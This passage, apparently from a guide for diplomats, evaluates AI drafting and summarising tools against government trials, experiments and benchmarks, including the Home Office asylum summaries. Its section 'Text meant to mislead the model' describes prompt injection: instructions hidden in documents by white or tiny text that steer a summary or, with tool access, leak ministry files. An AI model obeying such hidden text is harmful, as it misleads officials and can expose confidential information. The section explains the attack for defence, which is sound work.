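The largest trial of such drafting ran in the UK from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations, including the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, gave 20,000 staff a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) puts the average saving at 26 minutes a day, and at 24 minutes for drafting documents.

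The time savings are users' own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, staff chose a range for their daily saving, from under five minutes to over an hour, and the service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The survey received 7,115 replies, equal to about 36% of the licences, and had no comparison group. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving. Policy teams struggled with nuance and with sources that contained contrasting opinions, and much of what a foreign ministry reads is of this kind.

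Two of the participating departments published closer studies. In one, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked the holders of 1,000 licences to log each use of Copilot for a week, and got 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 uses. About 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers. For each task, users recorded how long it took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts counted the time as lost if the user had thrown the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was available. After this adjustment, Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a report or briefing and 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes) on writing an email.

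The analysts also watched staff do set tasks, and there Copilot saved almost no time on emails. Users took 7 minutes 30 seconds on average, and non-users took 7 minutes 43 seconds. A marker who did not know which emails were written with Copilot gave those emails 4.7 out of 5 for quality and the others 3.5. However, only six users and five non-users took part, across four kinds of task, so one fast typist could have changed the result.

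The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity. It had collected little data on the question, so this does not show that productivity stayed the same. Six colleagues without licences, whom the researchers consulted separately, had not noticed any improvement either. Licence holders also used Copilot lightly, averaging 1.14 actions each per working day according to Microsoft's dashboard. It would be hard to save 26 minutes a day at that rate.

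Unlike the other two trials, the Department for Work and Pensions' trial, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025, had a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users from similar grades and business areas, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. For writing emails, the estimated saving was 25 minutes. Both groups reported their own times, and the licences had gone to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated.

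The estimated saving of 19 minutes depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without any, the estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health barely changed it, but adding interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department says this is because people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That may be right, but the surveys measured interest in AI after months of the trial, when using Copilot could have raised it. Adjusting for something the tool has changed can distort the estimate.

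The 19 minutes is the average of the department's estimated savings on eight tasks, not the total saved in a day. The estimates ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Added together, they come to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users thought they were saving over an hour. The comparison is better evidence that Copilot saves some time than of how much time it saves.

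In diplomacy, the main figures come from the State Department's survey of StateChat users between 26 August and 26 September 2025. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that 3,700 employees started the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Of the regular users, 90% reported saving time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours per week per task. Staff chose whether to take part, so people who liked StateChat may have been more likely to answer. The department warned against drawing statistical inferences from the results.

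Others have still multiplied such answers into totals. The Technology Modernization Fund gives an average saving of 2 hours a week and projects that StateChat will save nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. Its figure for the most common uses is 20,000 hours a week, or about 1 million hours a year, so the rest would have to come from other uses or from growth.

Some self-reported estimates of the time AI saves are similar. The British figure of 26 minutes a day is a little over two hours a week. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites a St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank study in which AI users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. But Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced that employees in its ChatGPT pilot reported saving 95 minutes a day, or nearly eight hours a week. The tools and jobs differed, but a gap this wide is a reason not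 to use any of these figures in staffing plans.

### How far newer evidence goes

Most of these trials tested tools from 2024, and none tested a model released in 2026. Newer models should produce fewer drafts that officials have to discard. But they could also change how carefully officials check the drafts, so the savings measured in these trials can't be treated as a minimum.

The most recently published survey, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 but used answers collected in March 2025 from 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. More than 70% of those using generative AI used it to write emails, the most common task. About 80% of users thought it made them more productive, while 45% worried about its accuracy. The researchers recruited people through an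 online research panel and did not weight the answers, so the sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with such tools.

Experiments outside government have better designs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, in which people finished professional writing tasks, including delicate emails, about 40% faster with generative AI. Across the studies reviewed, the gain in speed was much more reliable than any gain in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers a large randomised trial among customer-service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but they came back for further help as often as before. Weaker staff gained most, while the best performers got lower ratings and resolved fewer problems.

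A ministry should expect something similar if it measures success by how pleased people are with their drafts. A polished reply that fails to answer the embassy's question will bring a second note, so the ministry could easily test its replies by counting follow-up notes. The Alibaba result is also a reason not to make every desk officer use the tool, since an officer who already writes a good visa note in six minutes has little to gain.

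### Why saved minutes may not become output

Some of the time saved with Copilot goes on work that nobody did before. In the Business and Trade diaries, editing documents with Copilot seemed to save 1.7 hours per task. The saving fell to 0.4 hours once the analysts allowed for discarded output and tasks that users did only because they had the tool. The extra editing may have improved the documents, but it did not free up time for other work.

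Checking the output also uses up some of the time saved. A few interviewees at the Department for Work and Pensions found that verification cancelled the saving, and one thought it would have been better to do the job by hand. Regular StateChat users who saved no time cited poor responses, time spent on verification, and weak links to the systems they already used. The US General Services Administration reported that in a 2025 survey of its own staff, inaccurate content and poor output were the joint top barriers to using its chatbot more, at 33% each.

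Even a real time saving may be hard to use, because ten spare minutes between meetings is not enough to write a policy paper. Some Business and Trade staff used theirs for training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them without adding to the department's output. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time spent it on other work, but nobody measured what that work produced. In a foreign ministry, how quickly a message goes out often depends on clearance. If a note waits two days for the legal adviser, writing it 20 minutes faster will not get it to the embassy any sooner, and if every desk drafts faster, the adviser's queue will grow.

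Managers may also ask for more work. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 29% of users said generative AI had raised what people expected of them at work. More than half said so in South Africa, where use was highest, but fewer than 20% did in the UK, the EU or the US. Higher expectations could lead to more finished work, or only to more drafts that someone has to check.

### When a draft pays for itself

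A desk can work out its own break-even point with a watch and a simple formula. Let *M* be the time to write a message by hand, *I* the time to instruct the tool, *C* the time to check and correct its draft, and *f* the share of drafts so poor that the official starts again by hand. The average saving per message is

M − I − C − f × M

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, in minutes.

| Case | By hand | Instruct | Check | Drafts redone | Average saving |
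|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft is usable | 40 | 5 | 15 | None | 20 |
| Some drafts fail | 40 | 5 | 15 | 1 in 10 | 16 |
| Checking is slow | 40 | 5 | 35 | 1 in 10 | −4 |
| A good template exists | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1 in 10 | −11 |

In the second case, the official wastes 20 minutes on each failed draft and then spends the usual 40 writing the message. Averaged over ten messages, the rewriting adds 4 minutes to each, which reduces the saving from 20 minutes to 16. At the same failure rate, the tool breaks even when checking takes 31 minutes.

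Checking time matters more here than the failure rate. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, half of the drafts could fail before the desk lost time overall. But an official who has to find the file, read the embassy's note and confirm each date with another office can easily need more than 31 minutes. Much of that work would also be necessary for a note written without AI, so a fair test counts it for both methods.

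The last row applies to the parking note. Someone who opens last year's version and changes six details may finish in ten minutes, and using the tool would not be faster. The tool is more useful for a letter that is routine in substance but has no close precedent, such as a reply that combines three earlier answers.

The formula leaves out errors that get past the check, which the previous section covers in its comparison of error rates and harm. The easiest way to improve the formula's result is to check less, so a desk that reports only minutes saved will look better when its staff read drafts less carefully. In 51% of the emails in the Business and Trade diaries, users spent less time on quality assurance with Copilot than without it. The drafts may have been cleaner, or users may have read them less closely, but the diaries don't show which.

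### What suggestions do to the writer's opinions

Measuring drafting time also misses any effect the AI has on the official's own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, tested for such an effect with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's suggestions shifted both the opinions in people's posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

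The newest follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), covered more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science Advances published it in March 2026. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It appeared even in people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Showing people similar arguments as fixed text had a weaker effect.

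Most participants did not notice the bias. The researchers tried warning people before the task and telling them about the bias afterwards, but "nothing helped", team member Mor Naaman told Scientific American.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation of how AI suggestions influence what people write. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The GPT-3-based assistant typically offered text after a two-second pause in typing, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. People then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching their memory for a point of their own. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted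 directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could have changed anything.

These experiments used deliberately slanted assistants on questions where ordinary people hold weak opinions. Confirming a passport number involves no opinion that an assistant could shift. The risk is greater when an official asks for a draft recommendation before deciding what to recommend, particularly because models have foreign policy biases that no ministry chose.

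Ordinary assistants can also change how a message comes across, even if nobody has built in a slant. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. They then edited versions by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until the text reflected their views. The writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Readers who did not know which texts involved AI rated the AI versions 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more politically extreme. They also saw less anger in those versions.

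How angry a protest note sounds is part of its message. Röttger and colleagues did not test diplomatic texts, but a shift like the one they found could make a complaint sound surer of its facts and friendlier than the ministry intended. Stating the ministry's position in the prompt may not prevent this. When the researchers explicitly told the models to preserve the writer's stance, the texts were no less extreme. Warning the writers did not make them edit more, either.

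Giving the model more of the writer's own words reduced the distortion. Across 20 ratings, the average shift was 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. When tone matters, an official can therefore write a rough version and ask the model to rewrite it, although this loses much of the time saved.

An official who writes their own version first can compare the AI's draft with it, but this offers little protection if they don't make the comparison. Everyone in the study had already written their own paragraph, and they still preferred the AI's in 63% of cases.

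## Summarising long policy documents

A model's summary of a 200-page report is harder for an official to check than a letter it drafts for them. The official can compare the letter with what they meant to say, but checking the summary means reading the report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The information a summary is likely to lose depends partly on how the software handles long texts.

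### Three ways to handle a long text

Software can give the model a whole document at once if the document fits into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at one time. A window of 128,000 tokens, a common size in recent years, holds very roughly 200 pages of English. If the document is longer, part of it has to be left out. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cuts over-long documents from the end. In a ministry, that rule would remove the annexes, which often contain the reservations and exceptions. Before relying on a tool, an official should find out whether it cuts long files and whether it warns the user when it does.

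Models tend to give less attention to the middle of a text, even when the whole text fits in their context window. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested five models on European Parliament debates. When a model read a whole debate at once, its summary under-represented the people who had spoken in the middle.

Software can also split the document, summarise each part and merge the results. In the European Parliament tests, this method consistently corrected the bias against the middle. But it separates passages that belong together. If chapter 2 of an agreement grants fishing rights and chapter 9 suspends them in the spawning season, neither chapter's summary will show the conflict, and the merged version may mention only the rights. Each point can also be dropped at two stages, when its part is summarised and when the summaries are merged. A caveat with a 90% chance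 of being kept at each stage would reach the final text 81% of the time.

Splitting the text did not remove every imbalance. Most of the models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely than other speeches, and speakers of less widely used languages got worse results with either method.

Retrieval starts from a question instead. The software divides the document into passages and gives the model only those that best match the question. This suits a question like "What does the report say about port fees?", and the tool can show the passages it used. It works much less well for "What in this report should worry the minister?", because the worrying passage may share no words or ideas with the question. A passage can also lose its meaning out of context. For example, the software may find the paragraph that sets a fee but miss the exemption two pages later.

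An official with a narrow question should normally choose retrieval, and one who needs an overview of a very long report should have it summarised in parts. For a 20-page paper with a continuous argument, processing the whole text at once is better. Many tools don't show which method they use, so the official may have to ask the team that runs them.

### Eight kinds of error

These examples come from an imaginary report on fisheries talks between Arden and Belmar, the invented countries from the parking note.

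| Error | The report | The faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped actor | Belmar asked Arden to suspend patrols | Arden asked Belmar to suspend patrols |
| Wrong number | Catches fell by 15% | Catches fell by 50% |
| Dropped negation | The two sides did not agree to share patrol data | The two sides agreed to share patrol data |
| Wrong date | Ministers signed on 3 May, and the agreement takes effect on 1 July | The agreement takes effect on 3 May |
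| Invented cause | Exports fell after the port closed | Exports fell because the port closed |
| Lost qualifier | Belmar will accept inspections if Arden pays for them | Belmar will accept inspections |
| Over-generalisation | Three of the nine coastal districts reported illegal fishing | Coastal districts reported illegal fishing |
| Omission | An annex records Belmar's reservation on Article 4 | No mention of the reservation |

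Most of the faulty lines differ from the report by only a few words, and all of them are fluent. In diplomacy, dropping a qualifier may be the most dangerous error, because the condition is often what the two sides are negotiating. A minister who reads that Belmar will accept inspections might thank its ambassador for a concession Belmar has not made.

The invented cause is a different problem because it may be true. The port's closure may well have reduced exports, but the report's authors did not say so, and they may have had a reason not to.

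Some of these errors are also harder for software to detect. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic checkers have become fairly good at catching swapped names and dropped negations, but still have difficulty catching shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events. These harder errors are common in sentences that combine information from several places, which are the sentences an official most wants from a summary. Asking for the summary again may not expose the error, because a model often repeats it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that, on invented financial texts, repeated answers all had the same meaning in 99% of the cases with a wrong answer.

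### The case that models now match people

Several research teams have concluded that models summarise as well as people. Pu and colleagues argued in 2023 that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary, because readers in their study preferred the models' summaries. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models summarised news articles about as well as professional freelancers. Other researchers found fewer unsupported statements in model summaries than in human ones.

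An early government test suggested the opposite. Amazon ran it in 2024 for Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, using Meta's Llama 2 70B. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which quotes press coverage, reports that the model and ten staff summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff 81% and the model 47%. Newer models had already overtaken Llama 2 when the results came out, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

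Liu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison between March and May 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 on five collections of material, including EU laws in all 24 official languages. People rated the summaries of 1,820 items, 720 of them EU laws.

For each item, three raters saw the source and six summaries, one by a person and five by models, in random order and without labels. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

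- informativeness, or how much of the important content it included
- faithfulness
- coherence
- conciseness

They then ranked all six. The researchers recruited the raters online and admitted only those whose scores on trial summaries were close to experts' scores. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed.

Raters preferred the human summaries in most comparisons, from 66% against the best of the five models to 90% against the worst. The best model's summary therefore beat the human one about a third of the time.

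The scores for separate qualities help explain why earlier studies favoured the models. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. A reader who gives only an overall impression may favour the smoother text without noticing what it leaves out.

The finding that people make more unsupported statements than models depends on what counts as support. Human writers often add background that is true but not in the source, and a strict check marks this as an error. Liu and colleagues therefore ran automatic checkers twice, once with the source and web pages as evidence and once with the source alone. With web evidence, the human summaries scored higher on average on all five collections. The table shows the results of the stricter check, roughly the share of claims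 that the source supported.

| Material | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Chinese web novels | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Groups of news articles on one event | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Recorded scientific talks | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Research papers, rewritten for the public | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The stricter check is the right one for most government work, because a summary of a treaty should contain only what the treaty contains. People still did better on everything except popular science, where a summary is also expected to explain the background. The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between them, because the checkers used GPT-5.4 and make mistakes. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that 15% of the claims in the EU's official summaries are false.

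### How far the human lead extends

Professionals wrote many of the human summaries, which could have made the comparison unfair to the models. To test this, the researchers paid 81 online workers to write 120 new summaries without AI. On every collection, the new summaries beat the models' on informativeness and faithfulness by more than the originals had. On EU laws, for example, the lead in faithfulness grew from 0.38 to 0.44 points. The new summaries could not have been in the models' training data, so the larger lead suggests that the models had benefited from seeing some of the originals.

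However, each worker could spend up to two hours on a document, while an official at the end of a long day might have only 15 minutes. The results show that careful people beat the models, but a hurried desk officer might not.

The models also worked under restrictions that a ministry doesn't have to impose. Each wrote its main summary in one attempt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words of English. Liu and colleagues tried other instructions on 120 documents. The numbers are the human win rates against the average of the five models, so a lower number means the models did better.

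| Instruction to the model | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a summary | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Detailed instructions for the type of document | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| List the main claims and their evidence first | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Write a draft, then correct it against the source | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The differences are small for a sample of this size, but they suggest that a bare request for a summary is the worst option. An official can ask for the three to five main claims and their evidence by adding one sentence to the request. Correcting a draft improved faithfulness more than coverage, and the researchers suspect that the models dropped points in which they had low confidence. An official who wants a cautious summary may therefore get one that omits more.

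Length may matter more than wording. The researchers divided the research papers into three groups by length and had the models score one another's summaries. Human summaries scored 0.18 points higher than the models' in informativeness for the shortest papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest. Their lead in faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.57. The models were slightly ahead in coherence on short papers but fell behind on long ones. The test covered only research papers and used models as judges, but policy papers are often long, and officials have the strongest reason to use a tool on the longest ones.

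The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source and rearranged its contents more. A person briefing a minister would move a reservation from page 180 to the first paragraph, whereas a model is more likely to leave it near the end, where the minister may not read it. An official can ask the model to order the points by importance to a named reader, which requires telling it what that reader has to decide.

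Newer models are now available from several of the same developers and should narrow these gaps, and Liu and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot. For the models of early 2026, the claim of equality holds for readability but not for content. A ministry should also consider what would happen without the tool. If nobody would otherwise read a 300-page consultation response, a summary with a few errors is useful for deciding whether someone should, but it is a poor basis for replying to the people who wrote the response.

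### Results on government documents

A ministry would get better evidence from tests on the kinds of documents it handles. The German benchmark MÖVE comes close. Its developers, at the German federal printing company Bundesdruckerei, tested 39 models in German on EU laws, Swiss court decisions, ministry publications and a small set of administrative documents that they had summarised by hand. The newest model dated from December 2025.

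Each model's score was the average of four measures. Two compared the meaning of its summaries with that of reference summaries, one checked whether its summaries made the same factual claims as the reference summaries, and one counted how many of its summaries were in German. Mistral Large 3 came first with 0.780. GPT-4o Mini and Phi-4, both much smaller models, followed with 0.770, and the tenth model scored 0.755. A score of 0.780 does not mean that 78% of a model's statements were correct. MÖVE does not test human summarisers, so it can help a ministry choose between models, but not between a model and an official.

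Some models that rank high overall rank much lower on particular types of document. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of the four collections but 27th on Swiss court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B was in the top four on three collections but 24th on the Swiss decisions. A ministry that chose either model for its average score could get poor summaries of case law. The average score was lowest on the German ministry publications, at 0.625. Those summaries had to be much shorter relative to the documents, and the reference texts, which came from the web, may have varied in quality.

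The scoring has weaknesses. GPT-4o Mini judged the factual claims, including those in its own summaries. It compared each summary with the reference, not with the full document, so a model could lose marks for including a true and important point missing from the reference. Dalerci and colleagues measured hallucination only in question answering, where average faithfulness was 0.76 on two collections with short passages and 0.54 on legal texts of about 5,500 words. They warn that the judge marked down correct paraphrases, but the drop is another reason to be careful with long documents.

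The most practical lesson from MÖVE may be that a small test set is feasible. Its hand-made collection has only 40 summaries. A ministry could have experienced officials summarise 40 of its own reports, list the points a good summary of each must include, and check each new model's summaries against those lists before adopting it. Forty documents are too few to show which of two good models is better, but they should show whether one of them regularly drops reservations.

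A summary can also misrepresent the balance of a debate. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008. A model identified which statements supported or attacked each proposal, both in the debates and in summaries of them written by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku.

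They then gave each proposal a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and each argument a starting strength of 0.2. Two supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. With no opposition, this moves the proposal's strength 36% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.68. One opposing argument of 0.2 would cut the net support to 0.16 and the proposal's strength to 0.58.

In one debate, a proposal to continue a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47, meaning slightly more opposition than support. In Haiku's summary, its strength was 0.89 because the summary kept three supporting statements and only one critic. Sonnet's summary included six critical statements, and the strength was 0.54. Across the two debates, the summaries correctly showed whether support or opposition was greater for between 19% and 53% of the proposals.

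The formula probably exaggerates this effect. Suppose a debate contains 20 direct arguments for a proposal and 10 against, and the summary keeps 4 and 2. The ratio is unchanged, but the strength rises from 0.55 to 0.62, because in a long debate the totals on both sides approach 1 and nearly cancel out. The share of arguments that support the proposal avoids this problem. In the debate on better regulation, it averaged 50% in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's, so Haiku's summary still has a clear tilt and Sonnet's has hardly any.

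Haiku itself sorted the arguments, and it agreed with human experts on 68% of test pairs. The study covers only two debates, so it is a demonstration of a method. But the failure it describes matters to diplomats, who often read a debate to learn how strong the opposition is. An embassy reporting on a parliament could ask the tool for the three strongest objections to each proposal, with the speakers' names, and check them against the transcript.

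### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The most detailed public record of summarisation in live government work comes from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises each transcript.

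The pilot ran for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

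Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without the tool. The caseworkers therefore tested a better set of summaries than the model had produced, and the 23 minutes cover only their own time, not the specialists'. Even so, 23% of the users surveyed said they were not fully confident in the summaries, though this is about six people, as only 26 replied. The summary helped 77% to understand the case quickly, by their own account, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

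The summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because they had to search the transcript for each point.

A sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups, and none of the faults that reviewers found related to the tool. No interviewee thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Both findings are reassuring but weak, because the pilot was too small to test for differences between most groups of applicants and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The Home Office itself called for a full evaluation after deployment.

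The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris said in a written answer that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). This requirement makes the 23-minute saving harder to interpret. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. But caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, and it may have helped them read the full transcript faster because they already knew the outline. The pilot did not record how much of each transcript they read, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

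The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, obtained more information about errors by working with two members of parliament and using freedom of information requests. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, states that the tool uses GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

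| Check | Summaries checked | Failed | Reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | All | 9% | Inaccurate or missing information |
| First review, 2026 | 203 | 45, or 22% | Not useful for understanding the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Second review, 2026 | 56 from the first review | 30, or 15% of the original 203 | Procedure unclear |

The Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. That may be right, but the criteria changed, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The Home Office has not published how it chose the 203 summaries. If they were a random sample, the second review's 15% would mean a true rate of roughly 10% to 20%.

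The new criteria may also miss some bad summaries. Illingworth found that the Home Office's specialists score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but that a low score on this point cannot fail it. Unless a reviewer fails it as not useful, a summary could pass even though it omitted the threat that made the applicant flee, as long as the rest was accurate. Any department that copies this scheme should make a serious omission a reason for failure.

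Illingworth and the Open Rights Group both estimate that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, so the specialists checked only around 0.3% of them. The number of summaries is unknown. Caseworkers sent seven reports to the error inbox in that time, a low number that probably reflects how rarely busy people report problems more than the quality of the summaries.

The Open Rights Group also notes that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases all affect the number of decisions, so the fall is not evidence that the tool slowed the work.

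The group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector has asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections. Applicants are best placed to notice a mistake about their own lives, but the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI.

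Caseworkers can ask a companion retrieval tool about conditions in a country, and it finds and summarises the relevant official policy notes. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 did not. The users saved an average of 37 minutes a case and said that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their questions. They still had to open the full policy note before relying on the tool's summary of it. That rule is easier to follow when the answer includes a reference, and the Home Office could have included references in its interview summaries too.

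### Text meant to mislead the model

All of these tests used documents whose authors were not trying to interfere with the summary. A ministry cannot assume that about everything it receives, because some of the foreign governments, companies and lobby groups that send it papers would benefit from a favourable summary.

The model receives the official's instructions and the incoming document as a single input, so it may follow a sentence in the document that looks like an instruction, such as a request to describe the proposal as uncontroversial. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The document's author can hide the sentence from human readers in white text on a white page, in tiny print or in the file's hidden data. Developers train models to ignore such text and add filters, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

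If a tool can only write summaries, the worst that text hidden in a document can cause is a misleading summary, but if the tool can also search the ministry's files or send messages, the hidden text might lead it to disclose information. A ministry should therefore give a tool that reads outside documents as little access to other systems as possible. Converting a file to plain text before summarising it can make hidden sentences visible to an official, although it doesn't stop the model from reading them.

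An author can also influence the summary without hidden instructions. A report might have a positive executive summary and put the bad results in a table on page 140. A model that relies heavily on the opening pages will repeat the positive version. When a document comes from a party with an interest in the outcome, an official can ask the tool to summarise only the body and then compare the result with the executive summary.

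## Checking a text against its sources

A reviewer has to check an AI-written summary against its source for statements the source does not support, and then read the source against the summary to find what is missing. The same procedure works for a drafted letter, whose source is the file: the incoming note, earlier answers and the official's own instruction.

### From the summary to the source

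The reviewer splits the text into single claims, finds the passage behind each one, and compares the two. The comparison should cover the details that most often go wrong: who did what, numbers, dates, negations and qualifiers. A claim is the smallest statement that could be false by itself, so one sentence often contains several. Suppose a summary of the fisheries talks between Arden and Belmar includes this sentence:

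> On 2 May, Belmar agreed to inspections of its 40 trawlers, which Arden had demanded since 2024.

| Claim | What the report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar gave its answer on 2 May | The same date, on page 12 | Correct |
| Belmar agreed to inspections | Page 12: it would accept them "if Arden bears the cost" | Condition missing |
| Belmar has 40 trawlers | Page 31: 40 vessels, of which 26 are trawlers | Wrong |
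| Arden had demanded inspections since 2024 | No passage found | Delete, or find another source |

The summary can't attribute the fourth claim to the report, although the claim may be true and the desk officer may remember the first demand. A word search speeds up checking, but a search for "inspection" will miss a paragraph about "boarding".

Judging a summary as a whole is quicker, but people who do this tend to accept summaries that contain a single error. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models score each sentence separately. On two collections, people's labels matched the average sentence score better than they matched the usual definition, and this held for all five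 models. People seemed to pass a summary when most of it was right. The evidence from the other two collections was weaker.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had passed but that contained at least one sentence all five models had rejected. An annotator compared 78 of these sentences with their sources and confirmed that 61 were wrong.

### Why a citation is not proof

Some tools put a reference beside each claim, which saves the reviewer a search. But the cited document may not exist, may be about something else, or may cover the right subject without supporting the claim. A reviewer who only glances at the reference will not catch the last problem.

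In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on web research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the maximum number of search steps from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

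The scoring was strict. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Other tests have produced better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

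*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. Three other models checked the claims against the videos' transcripts and descriptions. The strictest found 18.7% unsupported and the most lenient 3.7%. Unsupported claims more often overstated what was in the video or added a precise detail that was not there, such as a percentage, than contradicted the video outright. A reviewer should therefore be most careful with the exact figures that make a claim look well researched.

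These rates vary too much for a ministry to assume that any one of them applies to its own tool. The ministry can speed up checking by having the tool quote the exact words behind each claim and give their page number. An ordinary text search can confirm that the quoted words are in the source, and the reviewer can then decide whether they support the claim.

### From the source to the summary

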